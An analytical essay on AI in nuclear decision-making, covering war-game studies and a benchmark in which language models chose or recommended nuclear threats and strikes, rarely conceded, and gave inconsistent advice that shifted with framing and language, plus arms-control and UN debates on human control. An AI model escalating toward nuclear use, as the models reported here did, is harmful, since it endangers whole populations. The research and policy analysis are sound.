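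Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a random accident built into the game raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The 95 per cent figure may include a few games with no nuclear strike. Payne's category of tactical use covers every action above a certain level, and some of the higher ones, such as a strategic nuclear threat, do not involve firing a weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats. Accidents also made a player's action more aggressive than intended in 86 per cent of the games.

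The models' roles probably made them more aggressive too. Payne gave the leaders they played personalities, including a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. The models were playing to win a game and had not been asked for cautious advice. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that militaries already use them in decision support.

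Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing the advice models give. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and asked which of five actions a state should take, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

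Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, about 96 per cent of games would contain at least one. Choices in a crisis are not independent, but a modest rate per answer can still produce a very high rate per game.

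Both studies give reasons to doubt that a language model would steady a frightened leader. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. In Jensen and colleagues' test, three models chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. A leader who sees a crisis in those terms could describe it that way to the model and receive more aggressive advice.

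A leader might also get a different answer by asking again. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Language may matter as well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

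Payne's games also weaken one of Onderco and Zutt's objections to AI. They wrote that it could not understand intent, but the models in his games regularly reasoned about their opponents' goals and whether they were bluffing. The models still made serious mistakes. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it predicted restraint anyway and lost to a nuclear attack.

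### Why a leader might want an automatic system

Onderco and Zutt attribute the appeal of automation mainly to a lack of time. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested another motive, that a threat may be more frightening if the person making it cannot stop it from being carried out. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI would launch automatically.

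Among 800 members of the public, the automatic threat raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In a repeat with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, people again found the automatic threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

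The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, gave nearly the opposite pattern. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were about nine points less willing to defy the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. Because the results were uneven, the experiments are only moderate evidence that automatic threats work. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real government might struggle to prove.

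Onderco and Zutt's argument has a gap. Better cooperation between people and machines would help a government that wants to avoid mistakes, but not one that gives up control on purpose to frighten its opponents. Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has not made the kind of commitment to human control that some other nuclear powers have. Jensen and colleagues use a looser standard and count Russia among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form.

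### Where Lin and Shanahan would allow AI

Lin, a researcher at Stanford, is more precise than Onderco and Zutt about where AI belongs. He considers a use less risky if mistakes matter little, people have time to review the output, and they can check it against known facts. The risk is also lower if companies already use something similar, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and someone can limit the damage when it fails. Predicting when a missile part needs replacing meets most of these conditions, while judging within minutes whether an attack has begun falls short on several. Lin also thinks AI could help control who has access to nuclear weapons, for example by flagging signs that an employee has become unreliable.

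Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries more about AI outside the nuclear command system than inside it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, agrees that only humans should decide to launch, a principle the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024. But an AI error in an intelligence report or a conventional weapon system could pass from one system to the next and influence a nuclear decision without the leader knowing AI was involved. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

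Onderco and Zutt's question is harder to answer because a government could ban AI from its nuclear warning centre and still receive AI-written intelligence there. Outsiders also know little about present practice. Onderco and Zutt cited scholars who thought AI was already part of nuclear command in some form. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems, but he quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

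Another way to deal with a short warning time is to remove the need for a quick decision. Lin points out that a state without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch before an attack landed. He does not say whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles. But if B's leader could safely wait an hour, the officer in the warning centre would have time to call every radar station in the country.

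## Arms control for AI, cyber and hypersonic weapons

A government can give its officers more time to check a warning, but it needs agreements with its rivals to limit the missiles and hacking that shorten that time. Onderco and Zutt proposed counting hypersonic weapons under treaties and setting looser rules for how states use AI and cyber capabilities. So far the looser rules have been weak on nuclear command, where they matter most. China and the United States have promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but none of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises voted for a broader UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

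### Counting missiles and restricting behaviour

In their September 2020 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Onderco and Zutt called hypersonic missiles the easier case because states can count and track them and check each other's figures, as they did with older missiles. The problem is therefore "only" (their quotation marks) one of political will.

AI and cyber capabilities do not fit this method. Inspectors cannot count hacking operations the way they count missiles, and many of the people with the relevant skills work for companies or criminal groups. Onderco and Zutt therefore wanted future agreements to restrict behaviour more than capabilities, an approach known as behavioural arms control. They expected these agreements to be informal, with governments and other parties discussing which uses of AI and cyber tools are acceptable in the nuclear realm. They did not name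 the other parties, but AI companies are obvious candidates. The commentary suggests a direction for negotiators but does not draft any rules.

### What an inspector could check

Suppose states A and B, from the earlier examples, agree to limit their long-range gliders. A declares that 30 of its silos hold only ordinary ballistic missiles, but has secretly fitted gliders to the missiles in three of them. B's inspectors arrive at short notice, choose ten of the 30 silos at random and look at what each missile carries. They have a 72 per cent chance of opening at least one of the three. A also has to worry about satellites, which can spot new silos and flight tests.

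New START was an agreement of this kind between the United States and Russia, and it limited their long-range nuclear forces. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) explains that its provisions applied to gliders launched by intercontinental missiles, such as Russia's Avangard. The Russian defence ministry said it had shown an Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of the wider conflict with Washington, and the treaty expired three years later. Onderco and Zutt were right that politics was the obstacle here. No legally binding, verifiable agreement now limits the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers, according to a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

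They were less convincing about hypersonic weapons in general. New START did not otherwise cover missiles that spend less than half their flight on a ballistic path, which left out shorter-range gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles. Some of these are carried on trucks or ships, which are harder to find than silos. Péczeli suggests that a successor treaty could count ground-launched intercontinental gliders whatever they carry. Inspectors would then not need to check each glider's warhead type, but an officer watching one approach still would not know whether it was nuclear.

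Now suppose A promises that no AI will ever decide to launch its nuclear weapons. B's inspectors visit A's command centre and confirm that an officer has to turn a key to launch. They cannot tell whether the officer turns it whenever a launch recommendation appears on the screen, whether an AI wrote the assessment shown there, or whether A will install different software after they leave. A also has good reason not to show them the code, since B could use it to plan a cyberattack. B could read A's published doctrine and training manuals, question A's officers and rely on its own spies, but none of this would reveal a well-kept secret.

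A government that automates its retaliation to frighten its enemies has to tell them, so it would break the promise openly. A secret breach is more likely to come from a government that fears it will have no time to decide.

Some promises about behaviour are easy to check, however. Péczeli describes a proposal that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of nuclear attack. Anyone who tracks objects in orbit could see a violation. Williams (2024) notes in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* that the United States promised in 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and that 154 states later supported a UN resolution on the subject. Such a test leaves debris that other countries can detect. The division between capabilities and behaviour is therefore too simple.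 A rule is easier to enforce when outsiders can see violations, and they can rarely see a cyber intrusion or an AI system's influence on an officer.

Like Futter, Péczeli wants states to promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. She accepts that this would be difficult to verify, and suggests deterring violations by threatening to respond in kind. This is risky because the response would itself be an attack on a nuclear command system, perhaps by a government that had misidentified the original hacker.

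### The OSCE's cyber measures

Onderco and Zutt's model for informal agreements comes from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These states adopted eleven confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five in 2016. The measures are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and none limits the cyber weapons a state may own. States name contact points for cyber incidents, exchange information about their national policies and terminology, and can ask for consultations when an incident might cause political or military tension. Other measures encourage cooperation with private companies and the reporting of software flaws.

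If B's coastal radar goes offline during a standoff, B's officials could call A's contact point and ask whether A is responsible. A's denial alone would not be very convincing, but A might also share evidence that a criminal group was using the same malware elsewhere. This could calm a crisis that develops over days, but it would hardly help an officer who has seven minutes to assess a missile warning.

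The measures did not prevent Russia's cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They were meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, so a deliberate attack is not quite a fair test, but it shows that they do little to restrain a government that has chosen war. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also outside the OSCE. Onderco and Zutt recognised that extending such regional efforts to the rest of the world would be crucial but did not explain how to do so.

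In a nuclear version, governments might notify each other when they add AI to an early-warning system, or explain what tests the AI has passed. Rivals would find this information hard to confirm, but they could at least ask better questions about it.

### AI as a tool for verification

The new technologies could also help inspectors. In their Vienna presentation of October 2020, Onderco and Zutt gave AI and remote sensing as examples.

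Satellites photograph missile bases repeatedly, and a computer vision program can compare each new image with earlier ones. If it finds fresh digging or an unfamiliar vehicle, a human analyst examines the image, and the government can ask for an explanation or an inspection. Péczeli writes that analysts already use AI to identify objects in satellite images and process large amounts of data.

Mistakes by AI are less dangerous in verifying arms control than in early warning, since a false alarm about a silo only wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. But satellite images cannot show warheads stored under a roof or software inside a command centre. AI therefore helps most in verifying limits on weapons that inspectors can already count, and hardly helps in verifying commitments about AI itself.

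Shanahan warns that AI that could reliably track a state's mobile launchers and submarines would make that state doubt it could retaliate after an attack. A program that checks whether one state has 20 mobile launchers could also help a rival target all 20. Negotiators can reduce this problem by having the first state display its launchers at agreed places and times, but they cannot stop the rival from using the same program between displays.

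### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the kind of informal promise that Onderco and Zutt had in mind, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement supports part of their case, because two rivals agreed on a rule about AI without having to count anything.

But the rule covers only the decision itself, not early warning or advice, where AI is more likely to influence a leader. It is also nonbinding and has no means of verification. Biden left office two months later, and in 2025 Shanahan wrote that it remained to be seen whether later administrations would follow through.

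Péczeli quotes a clause on human control of nuclear weapons from the US State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI. Shanahan points out that the clause was only in the original draft, and that the final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in a 2022 UN working paper, though without referring to AI.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution, which Mexico had introduced, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start a nuclear attack by themselves. They would then report voluntarily on how they carry out the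 policies, "without prejudice to national security". The resolution also calls for confidence-building measures and research on AI in verification, which brings it close to what Onderco and Zutt had proposed five years earlier.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists France, Britain, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

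These governments' opposition to the resolution does not show that they want AI to launch their weapons. The resolution notes that France and Britain have long promised human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. They may have objected to the General Assembly making demands about their command systems, or to being asked to disclose how those systems work. The most relevant American explanation available concerns a different resolution, on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation as warning against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, but reversed its position after a change of president.

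These cases suggest that nuclear powers will promise what they already intend to do, as long as the promise is short and they choose the wording. They resist when other countries ask for details. Norms can still matter, because a government that has publicly ruled something out may find it harder to justify doing it later. But there is no evidence yet that any state has changed its nuclear command system because of such a promise.

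### The NPT and its 2026 conference

Onderco and Zutt also wanted a change of thinking that would help diplomats bring emerging technologies into NPT discussions. The treaty's parties meet for a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus. Progress was slow even before 2026. Williams found that the draft outcome of the 2022 conference used the word "technology" 27 times, but only once about the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. That passage was a request that nuclear-weapon states study the vulnerabilities and avoid related actions that could increase nuclear risks. Russia then blocked the document because of its references to Ukraine.

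AI received more attention at the 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, but the result was weaker. The first draft, circulated on 6 May, called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that many states supported this language, while several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. The draft also mentioned the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and interference with command systems, two of the dangers that Onderco and Zutt's respondents stressed in 2020.

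The wording on human control survived until the third revision, dated 21 May. In that revision, the president of the conference replaced it with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). The final draft kept this phrase and dropped the passage on entanglement (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). On emerging technologies, the 2026 text would therefore have committed the nuclear powers to less than the failed draft of 2022.

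Accounts differ on who was responsible. InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that all five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, but they do not single out AI. Because the conference works by consensus, one state's firm objection could have been enough.

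The main dispute at the conference was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. AI did not cause the conference to fail. The conference president never put the draft to a decision, so even its mild reference to discussions is not agreed text.

In *Networked Nonproliferation*, his book on the treaty's 1995 extension, Onderco argued that the United States could not have made the treaty permanent through pressure or persuasion alone. He argued that it relied on other delegations, including South Africa's, to win over states that it could not. Human control had many supporters in 2026 but no sponsor of that kind among the nuclear powers. The United States had voted against the General Assembly resolution five months earlier and made Iran its priority in New York.

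Williams proposes a more modest step, a working group on science and technology within the NPT. It could bring in companies and younger technical experts, much as Onderco and Zutt wanted, and would not have to produce a treaty. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so the appeal adds pressure on nuclear-armed states but no new commitment from them.

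### Controlling qualities, or competing through arms control

Amy Nelson has proposed limiting the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, Nelson (2025) assessed whether cyber weapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons each favor the defender and are distinguishable. In the study of arms races, "distinguishable" usually means that a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. She found that all four could contribute to strategic stability, most plausibly if the technology spreads and arms control focuses on qualities.

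This view is more optimistic than the 2020 survey, but the two are compatible, because Nelson describes what the technologies could do under suitable rules, while the survey's respondents judged their effects without such rules. For gliders, limits on qualities could solve a problem that limits on numbers would not. If A and B agreed to put only conventional warheads on their gliders and to base them far from their nuclear missiles, an officer who saw a launch from a glider base would have some reason to think the warhead was conventional. This approach does less for AI, because a program that recommends a launch may look much like one that orders it.

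Péczeli starts by treating arms control as part of competition between great powers, which have often used it to preserve their own advantages. Her main historical example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, at which the leading naval powers limited their battleships. Tight budgets had already restricted shipbuilding in Britain, Japan and the United States. The agreement therefore partly recorded decisions they had made anyway, and competition then moved to smaller ships.

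She concludes from this that negotiators should start with weapons that a state has already decided not to build, such as nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles for the United States. The Biden–Xi statement fits this pattern, as neither government was known to want an AI that launches nuclear weapons. By this reasoning it was a sensible place to begin, but its success is little evidence of whether the two could agree on AI in early warning, which both may find useful.

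Péczeli also explains the lack of political will that Onderco and Zutt mention but do not analyse. She argues that China and Russia have little reason to accept limits while they believe they can outcompete the United States. Washington could make a broad offer now, with a poor chance of success, or build up its strength first and bargain later. She favours something in between. Her explanation of why talks stall is persuasive, but building up first may convince rivals to build more themselves instead of negotiating, a risk she treats mainly as a problem of domestic politics. She also writes about American strategy from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese analyst would describe the same competition differently.

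### From rules to coalitions

Onderco's later work focuses more on how groups form around rules than on which rules states should adopt. He co-wrote *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024), a Finnish working paper whose subtitle refers to "value-based coalitions". His Erasmus University Rotterdam profile also lists a 2025 article with Javadi and Sophie Vanhoonacker on "forum shopping" by EU members, in which governments choose the international body that suits them best.

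*Global governance of emerging technologies and the advocacy coalition framework* (Lo, Onderco and Polito, 2026) appeared in the journal *Politics* in August 2026. This seven-page introduction to a symposium sets out an approach and presents no new dataset. Lo and her co-authors argue that scholars of international relations have studied the geopolitics, economics and institutions of technology governance but have paid less attention to the beliefs of the people involved in it. They are especially interested in epistemic communities, networks of experts who shape how governments define a problem and what they think causes it.

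They propose to study these beliefs with the advocacy coalition framework, which political scientists first developed for domestic policy. The framework groups officials, experts, companies and campaigners by the beliefs they share, then traces how learning within and between the groups changes policy. The symposium applies it to cyber warfare, the editing of inheritable human genes, 5G networks and military AI, the subject of Onderco and Javadi's article.

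The framework suits Onderco and Zutt's proposal, since agreements that include companies and experts will depend on what those people believe. However, six of the nine states that voted against the General Assembly resolution have nuclear weapons, and their interest in keeping outsiders away from their command systems could be a simpler explanation for their votes than their beliefs. China's abstention is harder to explain this way, because it also has command systems to protect.
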